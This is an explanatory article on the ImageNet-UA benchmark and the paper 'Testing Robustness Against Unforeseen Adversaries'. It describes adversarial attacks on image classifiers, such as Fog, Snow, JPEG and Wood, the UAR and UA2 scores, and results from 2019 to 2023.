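# Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries and the ImageNet-UA benchmark

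## What is an unforeseen adversary, and how can one be simulated?

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* is a machine-learning paper about testing the security of image classifiers, programs that assign labels such as "black swan" to photographs. Daniel Kang, Yi Sun, Dan Hendrycks, Tom Brown and Jacob Steinhardt posted the first version in August 2019. They argued that a classifier can withstand the attacks its designers trained it on and still fail against others, so evaluators should test it on attacks the designers did not prepare for. They built several such attacks and an accompanying score called Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR). In later versions of the paper, the attacks became a public benchmark, ImageNet-UA, named after ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

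### Adversarial examples and the standard defence

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong but a person still reads it correctly. The paper's accompanying blog post, OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), gives the example of an altered photograph of a black swan. The alteration changes each pixel's red, green and blue values by at most 32 on a scale from 0 to 255. A person still sees a swan, but a standard neural network confidently mislabels the picture.

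Anyone who studies such attacks has to fix a threat model: the set of changes an attacker can make, and what the attacker knows about the system. Most researchers have put a limit on changes to the pixel values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, and the attacker adds to it a second list of the same length, the perturbation δ. There are three common ways to measure how big δ is:

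- L∞ is the largest change to any single number, max |δᵢ|.
- L2 is the Euclidean length of the whole change, √(Σδᵢ²).
- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, Σ|δᵢ|.

An Lp attack keeps one of these measures at or below a limit ε, the distortion size. The choice of measure greatly affects which changes are allowed. Adding 1 to every number in the image gives an L∞ size of 1, an L2 size of about 388 and an L1 size of 150,528. Changing a single number by 100 gives a size of 100 on all three measures. A faint change everywhere therefore meets an L∞ limit of 1 but exceeds an L1 limit of 100, and the reverse is true for one bright dot.

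The standard method for finding a perturbation that works within the limit is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker starts from a random permitted perturbation and computes the gradient of the model's loss, which shows how a small change to each pixel value would raise or lower the model's error. The attacker then takes a small step in the direction that most increases the loss. If that step leaves the permitted set, the attacker moves back to the nearest permitted point, which means clipping every entry of δ to between −ε and ε for L∞, or shrinking δ until its length is ε for L2. The attacker repeats this tens or hundreds of times. PGD needs white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model's internals.

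Adversarial training, the standard defence, uses the same procedure during training. At each step, the developer attacks the current model and then updates it on the attacked images, paired with their correct labels. The finished model usually resists that attack far better than an ordinary one, but it usually also loses some clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unattacked images.

### Why test on attacks the designer did not expect?

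The latest revision of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019, revised 2023) makes the argument most fully, starting from the claim that real attackers need not respect an Lp limit. There was good evidence for this by 2019. Researchers had fooled classifiers with fake eyeglasses, stickers and 3D-printed objects, and models hardened against L∞ changes still failed on slightly rotated or shifted images. For the general point, the paper cites *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), which argues that researchers who study a set of attack rules for security reasons should give at least one realistic case that fits them.

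"Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries" next argues that developers will not know in advance which attack they will face, because attackers adapt. In its example, online advertisers perturb the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained only on the previous generation of ads, and the contest keeps escalating.

The source for that example, *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018), describes a slightly different situation, an arms race over page markup. The ad blocker uBlock looked for the "Sponsored" caption on Facebook posts, and Facebook responded by scrambling the HTML behind the caption in ways users wouldn't notice. Some ad blockers were moving towards visual detection to get around this. Adblock Plus, for instance, had a project that used a neural network to find ads in screenshots. The researchers made the ads with perturbed pixels themselves to show what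 advertisers could do next, and the perturbed content misled seven visual detectors with a 100% success rate.

The ad-blocking example is good evidence that attackers adapt, although the pixel attacks were a prediction. It does little to support the claim about Lp limits, because Tramèr and colleagues think the usual small-perturbation threat model is "entirely appropriate" for ad blocking. The ad network wants to get one particular ad past the blocker without the user noticing anything.

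Researchers mostly test a defence against the same attack they trained it on. A model may score well on this test because it has become hard to fool in general, or because it has learned to cope with one kind of distortion. Researchers can only tell which by testing the model against an attack that wasn't used in training.

Kaufmann and colleagues give the quantity they want to measure a formal definition. Let f be the classifier, (x, y) an image and its true label from a distribution D, and A an attack from a distribution 𝒜 of attacks. Let S be the set of images that attack A can make out of x. Unforeseen robustness is then

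E over (x, y) ~ D and A ~ 𝒜 of [ min over x′ in S of 1{f(x′) = y} ].

The term inside the brackets is 1 if the classifier classifies every image in S correctly and 0 otherwise. The average runs over images, as in ordinary adversarial accuracy, and also over attacks. Because the designer of the defence is not allowed to use the attacks in 𝒜, the average measures how well the defence carries over to them.

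An unforeseen attack is one that the designer did not know of or train against, and that leaves the true label unchanged. Without the condition on the label, an attacker could just paint the picture black. OpenAI described a practical way to check this condition for the 2019 attacks, which is to look at the images each attack produces at different distortion sizes and keep to the range in which a person can still recognise them.

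### Who did the work, and when

Kang and Sun were equal first authors. Kang was in Stanford's computer science department and Sun in Columbia's mathematics department, and both did part of the work at OpenAI. Steinhardt, the last author, was at OpenAI and UC Berkeley. Grants from the US National Science Foundation and a fellowship from the Simons Foundation paid for some of the research. Records from Open Philanthropy, a funder with a programme on risks from advanced AI, also show a payment of $2,351 to Kang, Steinhardt, Sun and Alex Zhai for the technology costs of studying robustness "to unforeseen adversaries". After the first version of the paper, Steinhardt's group at Berkeley was awarded $1,111,000 over three years for work on several topics, including robustness, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* (2019).

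The same five authors had released a shorter study in May 2019, *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), which examined how far hardening a model against one attack also protects it against another. They used 32 attacks, made up of five types (L∞, L2, L1, JPEG and Elastic) at six or seven distortion sizes each. They took every tenth class of ImageNet, a subset that later work calls ImageNet-100, and trained copies of ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, against each type of attack over a range of sizes. Then they ran every attack against every trained model. For each image, they picked one of the 99 wrong labels at random and altered the image to make the model predict that label. During training, they drew the distortion size at random between zero and a maximum and updated the model only on attacked images.

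Training against the Elastic attack, which warps the picture, transferred poorly to other attacks. At sizes of 4 and above, it generally raised accuracy against strong Elastic attacks but lowered accuracy against all the others. L2 training did slightly better than L∞ training, giving slightly lower accuracy against L∞ attacks but higher accuracy against everything else. From this, Kang and colleagues claimed only "some evidence" for L2.

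"Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries" also shows that comparing attacks can easily mislead if their ranges of ε don't match. Attack strength grows with ε, but an ε of 4 means something different for each attack. With deliberately mismatched ranges, the L1 and Elastic attacks looked stronger than they did in the full results. Earlier studies had used a single size per attack, on lower-resolution images. The paper cautions that its search for the worst elastic warp may not have fully succeeded, even with extra steps. If it didn't, the models are less robust to Elastic than the reported results indicate.

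The longer paper has four versions. The first, dated 21 August 2019, introduced UAR but did not use the name ImageNet-UA, which first appeared in the version of 9 June 2020. Revisions followed on 9 July 2023 and 30 October 2023. The October version lists eleven authors, with Maximilian Kaufmann first, and uses a rebuilt set of attacks and a different score. Numbers from different versions can seldom be compared directly.

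### How the attacks work

Four of the attacks in the 2019–2020 work were new: JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor. They share a design that Kaufmann and colleagues later wrote as x′ = A(x, δ), where the function A turns the original image x and a set of hidden variables δ into the attacked image x′. As long as A is differentiable, the gradient of the model's loss passes back through it to δ, so PGD can optimize δ as it does in an Lp attack, where δ is a change to the pixels. The attacker needs no separate generative model or slow trial-and-error search.

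**JPEG.** JPEG compression divides an image into small patches and uses the discrete cosine transform to express each patch as a mixture of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine ripples. It then rounds the strength of each pattern. The attacker can change each strength by at most ε, a constraint written as ‖JPEG(x) − JPEG(x′)‖∞ ≤ ε, where JPEG(x) is the transformed image. PGD searches for the best changes within this limit, and an inverse transform turns the resulting strengths back into pixels. Changing one strength affects the whole patch, so the distortion has a different texture from ordinary L∞ noise even though the constraint has the same mathematical form. The attack first appeared in the May 2019 study.

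**Fog.** Computer-graphics programmers make artificial fog with the diamond-square algorithm, which dates from 1982. It starts with values at the four corners of a square. The centre gets the average of the corners plus a random offset, and the midpoint of each side gets the average of its neighbours plus another random offset. The algorithm repeats this on the smaller squares, with smaller offsets, until every pixel has a value. The large early offsets produce banks of fog, and the small later ones produce wisps. In the attack, PGD sets these offsets instead of leaving them random, and the program lays the resulting fog over the photograph.

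ImageNet-C, a benchmark of "common corruptions" by Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, includes random fog, which inspired the fog attack. Random fog shows how often a classifier fails on a typical foggy picture, whereas the attack optimises the fog to test whether an attacker can find any fog of a given strength that makes the classifier fail.

Optimising the hidden variables can reduce accuracy far more than setting them at random. Kaufmann and colleagues measured the difference for the eight main attacks of their October 2023 version, which do not include Fog. An ordinary ResNet-50 had 55.2% accuracy with random hidden variables and 1.6% when PGD optimised them. For a ResNet-50 with L2 adversarial training, the figures were 43.2% and 13.9%. Choosing between the two networks by their accuracy on random corruptions would therefore have favoured the one more vulnerable to an attacker. Making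 many random tries does not close the gap either. In a separate comparison, a randomised search with 1,000 tries per image left accuracy at 74.1%, while the gradient method reduced it to 7.2%.

Gilmer and colleagues would want the Fog attack to correspond to an identifiable attacker, but one is hard to name because nobody can control real fog. The case for Fog has to rest on its use as a stand-in for attacks that a designer did not foresee. It is strong and looks nothing like pixel noise, so a designer who trained a model only on pixel noise has not prepared for it.

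The **Snow** attack starts with an array that is almost all zeros, in which each non-zero entry stands for one flake. A convolutional filter spreads each of these entries into the shape of a snowflake. PGD adjusts only the non-zero entries, so the attacker can change how bright each flake is but not its position.

**Gabor.** Gabor noise, another graphics technique, is built from Gabor kernels, which are small patches of parallel stripes that fade out towards the edges. The program again starts from a sparse array, applies kernels at the non-zero entries and adds up the results, producing a dense rippling texture over parts of the picture. PGD sets the entries of the array.

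Elastic is adapted from a 2018 attack by Chaowei Xiao and colleagues. It assigns each pixel a small displacement and fills the pixel with the colour found at the displaced point. Kang and colleagues limited the displacements to ε, then blurred the displacement field with a 25-by-25 Gaussian filter to keep the warp smooth.

The L1 attack required a different search method because returning to the permitted set is awkward when the L1 limit and the limits on pixel brightness both apply. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* uses the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which avoids that step. In each round, the algorithm ranks the pixel values by gradient size and pushes the top ones to full brightness or to zero until the L1 budget runs out. It then averages the result with those of the earlier rounds.

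The code that Kang, Sun and colleagues published with the 2019 paper contains ten attacks, since it has L1 and L2 versions of JPEG as well. It gives six distortion sizes for each attack on ImageNet-100. The smallest and largest show how little the raw values of ε have in common:

| Attack | What the attacker adjusts | Smallest ε | Largest ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | pixel values | 1 | 32 |
| L2 | pixel values | 150 | 4,800 |
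| L1 | pixel values | 9,562.5 | 612,000 |
| JPEG (L∞ version) | strengths of wave patterns | 0.0625 | 2 |
| Elastic | displacements of pixels | 0.25 | 16 |
| Fog | diamond-square parameters | 128 | 8,192 |
| Snow | intensity of flakes | 0.0625 | 8 |
| Gabor | sparse array under the noise | 6.25 | 1,600 |

### Can a published attack stay unforeseen?

An obvious objection is that anyone designing a defence can foresee Fog once its description and code are public. The release even includes models trained against each of the ten attacks, because the UAR score compares a defence with such models.

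The attacks are for testing only. In 2019 OpenAI advised researchers to evaluate their models on distortions unlike those in training. The October 2023 text turns this advice into a rule that defences may not use the attacks in the test set. It also requires defenders to let the attacker compute gradients, because earlier work had shown that defences which only hide their gradients are ineffective. Kaufmann and colleagues set aside eleven further attacks, which now include fog, for designers to tune their methods on.

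The rule treats the attacks as a held-out test set, so it depends on designers' honesty. It can forbid training on Snow, but it can hardly stop a designer from trying five methods, looking at the Snow scores and publishing the best. The problem gets worse over time, because designers who keep the attacks out of training can still know about them. JPEG, Elastic, Snow and Gabor are all among the eight test attacks of 2023, and their code had been public for four years by then.

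## Does training against one attack protect against others?

Kang, Sun and colleagues trained copies of the same network against one attack each, then tested every copy against every attack. They first had to decide how strong to make each attack, because the strength can change the answer.

### Matching the strength of the attacks

In the June 2020 version of the paper, Kang, Sun and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 with Elastic, which warps the picture. The network had undergone heavy L2 training (ε = 9,600), and it resisted small distortions well but not large ones. A tester who tried only small distortions would conclude that L2 training protects against warping. OpenAI's blog post warned that testing too narrow a range of sizes can reverse the conclusion in this way.

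"Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries" sets a range of sizes, ε, for each attack. The minimum is the largest ε that does almost no harm to a network trained against that attack, which on ImageNet-100 means the network's accuracy stays within 3 points of the 87% that an ordinary network gets on clean photographs. The maximum is the smallest ε that either pushes the trained network's accuracy below 25% or makes the images confusing to people.

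The researchers repeatedly doubled ε within this range and kept the six sizes at which the trained networks' accuracies came closest to those for L∞ at sizes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. For Gabor, they kept 6.25, 12.5, 25, 400, 800 and 1,600 out of ten candidates from 6.25 to 3,200.

The attacks are only roughly matched in strength. At the largest distortion size, the best trained network gets 64.7% accuracy against Fog, but only 12.9% against L∞ and 1.1% against JPEG. Accuracy against Fog never came near the 25% cut-off, so what people could recognise must have set the limit for that attack. Almost any network would look better against Fog than against JPEG if raw accuracies were compared, so the researchers also needed a score that corrects for the difference.

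### ATA, UAR and mUAR

The correction uses Adversarial Training Accuracy (ATA), the best accuracy that a network of fixed design reaches against an attack when its designer trained it on that attack. For ImageNet-100 the fixed design is ResNet-50. Writing M(A, ε′) for a network trained against attack A at size ε′,

ATA(A, ε) = max over ε′ of Acc(A, ε, M(A, ε′)).

The training size ε′ can differ from the test size ε because a mismatch sometimes gives better accuracy.

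Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR) then compares a network M with these specialists over the six sizes:

UAR(A, M) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε₁, M) + … + Acc(A, ε₆, M)] / [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)].

Suppose a network's accuracies at the six attack sizes are 80, 70, 50, 20, 5 and 0, which sum to 225. If the attack is L∞, whose ATA values sum to 362.8, the network's UAR is 100 × 225/362.8, or about 62. If the attack is Fog, whose ATA values sum to 449.6, the same accuracies give a UAR of about 50. The score is lower because networks trained specifically against Fog are more accurate against it than networks trained specifically against L∞ are against L∞.

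A score of 100 means that a network does as well against an attack as the best networks trained against it, but that doesn't make it safe. Against JPEG, a score of 100 corresponds to an average accuracy of only about 59%. Even a network trained against the attack usually scores below 100, because ATA uses the best network for each attack size and no single network is best at all six. The code release includes the ATA values, so anyone can score a new network by running the attack at the six sizes, without doing any adversarial training of their own.

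The June 2020 version added a headline number, the mean over six attacks:

mUAR = ⅙ [UAR(L1) + UAR(Elastic) + UAR(JPEG) + UAR(Fog) + UAR(Snow) + UAR(Gabor)].

It leaves out L∞ and L2 because those are the attacks that designers commonly train on.

### The results of August 2019

The first version of the paper reported results for 87 trained models against 87 attacks, counting each type of attack at each size separately. Its clearest case of harm was L∞ training. A little of it raised accuracy against both L∞ and L1 attacks. With more, accuracy against L1 fell while accuracy against L∞ stayed about level, as OpenAI's post described. A designer who tested only against L∞ would have missed this drop. The weakness has lasted. *Auto-ART* (2026) examined four representative models in detail and found that the L∞-trained ones were consistently weakest against L1 attacks.

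Fog scores were low for every kind of training except training on Fog itself. Together with the high ATA values, this illustrates the paper's argument. A designer who knows about Fog can defend against it fairly easily, but training on other attacks gives little protection.

### Training on two attacks at once

The obvious remedy for poor transfer is to train on several attacks at once. In joint adversarial training, the developer attacks each training image in two ways and updates the network on whichever altered image gives the larger loss. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) introduced this method, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

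Joint training against L∞ and Elastic worked badly. In the June 2020 version, Kang, Sun and colleagues trained three networks against both attacks, doubling the attack sizes each time. Against Elastic, these joint networks had UAR scores of 63, 65 and 43, while networks trained on Elastic alone at the same sizes scored 68, 81 and 91. Against L∞, the joint networks scored 68, 35 and 69, while networks trained on L∞ alone scored 72, 83 and 89.

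Nothing about the attacks would explain the dip to 35 in the middle, so it may be due to chance in training, and any single result from joint training is hard to trust. Training on one attack seems to have given steadier results. They hardly changed when the researchers repeated part of the main experiment with new random seeds, which change the random choices made during training.

### The results of June 2020

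The second version reported a smaller set of 48 models, trained against eight types of attack at six sizes each. The table gives some of the ImageNet-100 results, including those for joint training against L∞ and L2 attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | UAR(L∞) | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, ε = 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, ε = 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L∞, ε = 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
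| L∞, ε = 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, ε = 600 | 84.7 | 61.9 | 40.0 |
| L2, ε = 1,200 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 46.8 |
| L2, ε = 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L2, ε = 4,800 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 50.5 |
| L∞ (8) and L2 (2,400) | 76.5 | 80.0 | 50.8 |
| L∞ (16) and L2 (4,800) | 68.4 | 81.5 | 50.9 |

As the L∞ training size increased from 8 to 32, the score against L∞ rose from 82.6 to 88.1, but mUAR fell from 42.2 to 31.8. Someone who checked only the L∞ score would have picked one of the two networks trained at the largest sizes, even though both were weaker against the other attacks and had lost 12 to 16 points of clean accuracy.

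L2 training did better. At ε = 2,400, it raised mUAR from 14.0 to 50.7 but lowered clean accuracy by about 10 points. Joint training on L∞ and L2 raised mUAR by only another 0.2, to 50.9, while taking twice the compute and lowering clean accuracy by another 8 points. Kang, Sun and colleagues recommended plain L2 training as the baseline.

L2 training only outperforms L∞ training when the training is strong. L∞ training at size 4 has an mUAR of 42.3 and a clean accuracy of 83.9%, and interpolating between the L2 rows at that clean accuracy gives almost the same mUAR. A designer willing to lose only about three points of clean accuracy therefore has little reason to prefer either. Beyond that loss, stronger L2 training keeps raising mUAR for a while, but stronger L∞ training does not.

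The researchers also tried defences that involve no attacks. AugMix, which trains a network on random mixtures of altered copies of each photograph, had an mUAR of 23.2, compared with 13.2 for a plain ResNet-50. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.2% to 95.1%. (These networks were trained on the full ImageNet collection, so their clean accuracies aren't comparable with those in the table.) AugMix raised the score against Elastic from 24.9 to 38.8, but the score against JPEG stayed at 1.8. Training a larger network on about a billion images helped less, raising its mUAR from 13.4 to 19.0.

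So AugMix is a cheap improvement, but it leaves a network far more exposed than L2 training does.

### Is that "little robustness"?

The abstract of the June 2020 version concludes that current defences "provide little robustness to unforeseen attacks". The L2 result does not fit this conclusion well. A network trained only against L2 changes to pixel values scored about half as high as specialists, averaged over six attacks not used in its training. It improved substantially against Elastic, Snow and Gabor, which look nothing like L2 noise. This transfer is considerable but partial, since specialists' scores were all above 80 and often above 90.

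Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) also found transfer of this kind in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*. They started with a network that already resisted L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They trained it further on Lp attacks and on others such as Snow and Fog, with three passes through the data per attack. Training on Lp attacks improved robustness to most of the others, but training on most of the others tended to reduce Lp robustness. The comparison is slightly biased against the non-Lp attacks because the network already had Lp robustness to lose.

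The abstract's wording is easier to defend for Fog, the one attack in mUAR against which L2 training brought no substantial improvement. An attacker free to choose would use Fog, and a good average across attacks would not help the defender. Tramèr and Boneh argue more generally that an average over attacks is not the best measure of security, and that the error rate against an attacker who picks the most effective attack for each image is more natural. A network with an mUAR of 50.7 could still be very weak by that standard.

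Another problem with the average is that Fog, Snow and Gabor make up half of mUAR, yet networks' scores on the three were correlated in the August 2019 version. If they partly measure the same thing, mUAR counts it up to three times. In its post, OpenAI suggested starting with L1, an L2 version of JPEG, Elastic and Fog, a set that includes only one of the three. The three do differ, since L2 training helped against Snow and Gabor but not much against Fog. Even so, a change of a few points in mUAR could come mostly from them.

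All of these scores may also be too high, because a search that misses images that would fool the network makes it look more robust than it is. In the June 2020 version, Kang, Sun and colleagues compared 50 steps of search with 200 and found only minor differences, so running the same search for longer would probably not change the scores much, though a different kind of search might.

Tramèr and Boneh found that networks trained jointly on L∞, L1 and L2 attacks could look more robust than they were. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose pixels are nearly all black or white, and the networks learned to ignore any change to a pixel below a threshold. An L1 or L2 attacker can push a few pixels past the threshold, but the gradient below it is zero, so it doesn't show which pixels to push. Gradient-based attacks therefore failed, while attacks that don't use gradients cut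 accuracy to about 50%. ImageNet photographs have few black or white pixels, so this exact effect is unlikely there, but UAR relies on gradient-based attacks and would miss a similar one.

As in the May 2019 study, each attack also had to produce one particular wrong label. That is harder than causing any mistake, so the accuracies used to compute the scores are higher than they would be if any wrong label counted.

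### A proof that some kinds of robustness conflict

Robustness to one attack could fail to transfer fully to others because the training methods are inadequate, or because no single network can resist all of the attacks. Tramèr and Boneh proved that the second case is possible, using an artificial classification problem.

Each input consists of d + 1 numbers and has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One number, x₀, is a strong clue to the label, drawn from a normal distribution with mean y and variance 1/α², where α is a constant. The other d numbers are weak clues, each with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d. A single weak clue is almost no help in predicting the label, but the sum of a few hundred predicts it quite reliably.

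An L∞ attacker with a limit of 2η can shift every weak clue towards the wrong label, moving its mean from yη to −yη. Their sum then indicates the wrong label, while x₀ barely changes. A classifier that relies on x₀ will resist this attack.

A spatial attacker rotates or shifts the image slightly. Tramèr and Boneh arrange the numbers in a grid and assume that such a movement only swaps x₀ with the number at one of N fixed positions. A classifier can resist this by ignoring those N positions and adding up the weak clues everywhere else, but then the L∞ attacker can fool it.

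The proof shows that no cleverer classifier escapes the problem. Suppose the L∞ attacker alters an input whose label is +1. The result has a strong clue for +1 and weak clues for −1. Now suppose the spatial attacker starts with an input whose label is −1. Among the N positions there will usually be some number that happens to look like a strong clue for +1, and the attacker can move it into the place of x₀. The two altered inputs are then almost impossible to tell apart, although their true labels differ, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The average error over the two attacks is therefore at least

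1/2 − O(1/√N),

where 1/2 is the error rate of guessing and the second term shrinks as N grows.

The effect is large even for modest parameter values. With α = 2, at least 200 weak clues and N = 49, which corresponds to shifts of up to 3 pixels each way, one classifier can keep its error below 10% against the L∞ attack and another can do so against the spatial attack. But any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5% across the two attacks. They also proved a similar conflict between L∞ and L1 in a variant where x₀ is always +1 or −1. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can then flip x₀, and the lower bound on average error is exactly 1/2.

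This fits the August 2019 finding that L∞ training reduced L1 robustness, but the theorem depends on a clean split between one strong clue and many weak ones. Tramèr and Boneh call such distributions much simpler than real-world data, and their CIFAR-10 experiments showed a much milder conflict. Networks trained separately against each attack got 71.0% against L∞ and 66.2% against L1. A network trained against both got 61.1% against an attacker who could use either, where the best possible result was 66.2%. The theorem also doesn't cover Fog, Snow or Gabor.

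Some of the poor results from joint training on ImageNet-100 can't be due to an unavoidable conflict between the attacks. In the June 2020 version, a network trained on L1 alone at size 306,000 scored 59 against L∞ and 87 against L1. Adding L∞ training at size 8 lowered the scores to 44 and 62, so a network of the same design can do better against both attacks than the jointly trained one did. Tramèr and Boneh's joint networks on CIFAR-10 reached 100% accuracy on their training images. Tramèr and Boneh suggested that these networks were memorising the images because they couldn't learn features that held up against both attacks. The same thing may have happened on ImageNet-100.

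Later methods have made joint training work better for attacks that the designer knows about. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) trains against a single attack that computes a step under each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most. In ImageNet-100 tests reported in *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), a model trained this way correctly classified 35.84% of images under all three of the L1, L2 and L∞ attacks. The newer paper's method, which sends each image to a suitable mix of expert networks, reached 39.65%, and its accuracy on unattacked images was 73.58%.

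An attacker can also combine attacks. UAR applies one attack at a time, so it does not test this. When Tramèr and Boneh mixed a weaker L∞ attack with a smaller rotation and shift, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 56.0%, from 65.7% against an attacker who had to choose between the two. Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) later proved in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* that, in a simple statistical setting, no linear classifier achieves more than trivial accuracy against such a combination.

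## What did the 2023 version of ImageNet-UA change?

Kaufmann and colleagues kept the paper's argument but replaced the score and most of the attacks and networks. Much of the team was also new. Kaufmann shared equal credit with Kang and Sun, and Hendrycks moved to last in the author list. Hendrycks and three other authors worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI. Steinhardt was still a co-author. Brown, by then at Anthropic, appears on the July 2023 version but not the October one.

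The 2023 version also uses the full ImageNet collection instead of ImageNet-100 for its main results, and it counts any wrong label as a success for the attacker. A smaller companion benchmark, CIFAR-10-UA, allows experiments that need less compute.

### One recipe for nineteen attacks

The new attacks follow the 2019 design, in which PGD searches over hidden variables δ such as the brightness of snowflakes. The 2023 text writes the limit on that search in the same way for every attack A. The attacker can turn an image x into any image in the set

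S = {A(x, δ) : ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε}, with p = 2 or p = ∞.

The familiar Lp limit is still there, but it applies to the hidden variables and not to the pixels.

The Wood attack, which the July 2023 text describes in detail, lays a pattern of tree rings over the photograph. The hidden variables are a coarse grid of small displacements, each with a horizontal and a vertical part. The program clips them to the limit ε, stretches the grid to the size of the image by interpolation, and adds the displacements to the coordinates of the pixels. It then works out how far each displaced point (X, Y) lies from the centre of the image and computes

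sin(√(X² + Y²))^β,

where β is a fixed setting. Without displacements this gives perfect concentric rings, and with them the rings bend. Finally, the program multiplies the photograph by the ring pattern. PGD searches for the bends that do the most damage. The attacker can't draw anything except bent rings.

Wood is one of eight core attacks. JPEG, Elastic, Snow and Gabor remain from the earlier versions, and three others are new:

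- Glitch greys out the picture, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colour channels separately within each bar.
- Kaleidoscope scatters randomly coloured polygons over the picture. PGD sets the colour inside each polygon and the brightness of the pixels along its border.
- Pixel divides the picture into blocks and blends each one towards its average colour. PGD sets the amount of blending in each block.

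Kaufmann and colleagues count all of their nineteen attacks except Elastic as new. Four of those eighteen date from 2019, so fourteen first appeared in 2023.

The core eight attacks were chosen for their variety and for their effect on networks of all sizes. The July text supports the claim of variety with a frequency analysis, which finds that Elastic and Pixel add mostly fine detail while Wood and Snow add broad patterns. Designers may tune on the other eleven attacks, which are also available for fuller evaluations. Leaving them out of the score saves computing time. *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience to adversarial examples, cites the restriction to eight attacks at three strengths as an example of how computing demands limit such tests.

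Moving Fog to the eleven attacks outside the main score makes the new test easier for models with L2 training, which had helped little against Fog. Mix, another of the eleven, blends the photograph with one from a different class. At high strength it could change what the picture shows, which would make it a poor choice for the main score.

### What UA2 gains and loses

The new score, Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy (UA2), is the network's plain accuracy averaged over the eight core attacks:

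UA2 = ⅛ Σ Acc(A, ε_A, f),

where f is the network and ε_A is a fixed distortion size for attack A. There are low, medium and high versions, and "UA2" without a label means the medium one.

UA2 drops UAR's comparison with specialist networks, which relied on ATA. Adding an attack to UAR meant adversarially training a series of networks against it, which would have taken a great deal of compute for fourteen new attacks on full ImageNet. UA2 is also easier to interpret, because a score of 20 means that the network labels 20% of attacked images correctly, averaged over the attacks.

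The drawback is that UA2 doesn't correct for how hard an attack is to resist. No network in the main results scores above 23.8% against Glitch. Testing networks trained specifically on Glitch would show whether better training could raise that figure, but UA2 doesn't use any. The headline score also uses only one size per attack, despite the earlier warnings about narrow ranges.

### The scores

The table shows some of the main results. Pixel values now run from 0 to 1, so an L∞ limit of 4/255 equals 4 on the earlier scale, and an L2 size of 5 equals 1,275. The L∞ column shows accuracy against PGD at 4/255.

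| Network | Adversarial training | Clean (%) | L∞ (%) | UA2 (%) | JPEG (%) | Kaleidoscope (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50 | L∞, 8/255 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50 | L2, 5 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 39.7 | 0.3 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | none | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 16.1 |
| ConvNeXt-base | L∞, 4/255 | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 | 39.0 | 2.5 |
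| ViT-base | L∞, 4/255 | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 | 52.6 | 8.1 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | none | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.3 | 46.2 |

Kaufmann and colleagues again recommend L2 training over L∞ training as a baseline, citing their scores of 13.9 and 10.0. L2's lead comes entirely from the JPEG attack. Over the other seven, the L∞-trained ResNet-50 averages 10.4% and the L2-trained one 10.2%. The lead also depends on how strong the training is, as it did in 2020. With the mildest training of each kind, the two networks have the same clean accuracy (69.1%) and the same UA2 (6.4). On CIFAR-10, L2 training led by 45.8 to 41.5, but when the researchers trained on a thousand times more images, produced by a generative model, the two kinds of training scored 51.2 and 51.5.

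The more surprising result is how well some networks did without any adversarial training. ConvNeXt-V2-large is a modern convolutional network, and it scored higher than either hardened ResNet-50 despite having no resistance at all to L∞ attacks. DINOv2 had the highest score. It is a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, and it learned from a huge collection of photographs without labels. (Another table in the paper gives DINOv2 a UA2 of 27.2 and an L∞ accuracy of 27.7, apparently by mistake, since its eight attack scores average 27.7.)

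Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that general progress in computer vision has partly carried over to unforeseen robustness. They compared ConvNeXt-V2 networks with first-generation ConvNeXt networks of the same size. At 198 million parameters, UA2 rose from 10.6 to 19.1, and it also rose at smaller sizes. The second generation added self-supervised pretraining, which needs no labels, and a new normalisation layer, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Larger networks also did better, with diminishing returns. CutMix, which pastes part of one training photograph into another, raised a ResNet-50's UA2 from 1.6 to 6.1.

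Some of this progress comes from higher clean accuracy. ConvNeXt-V2-large keeps 22% of its clean accuracy under attack (19.2 out of 87.3), while the L2-trained ResNet-50 keeps 25%. The higher UA2 of ConvNeXt-V2-large is therefore weak evidence that it is harder to attack than the ResNet-50. It does classify more images correctly under attack, which matters more to someone deploying a classifier.

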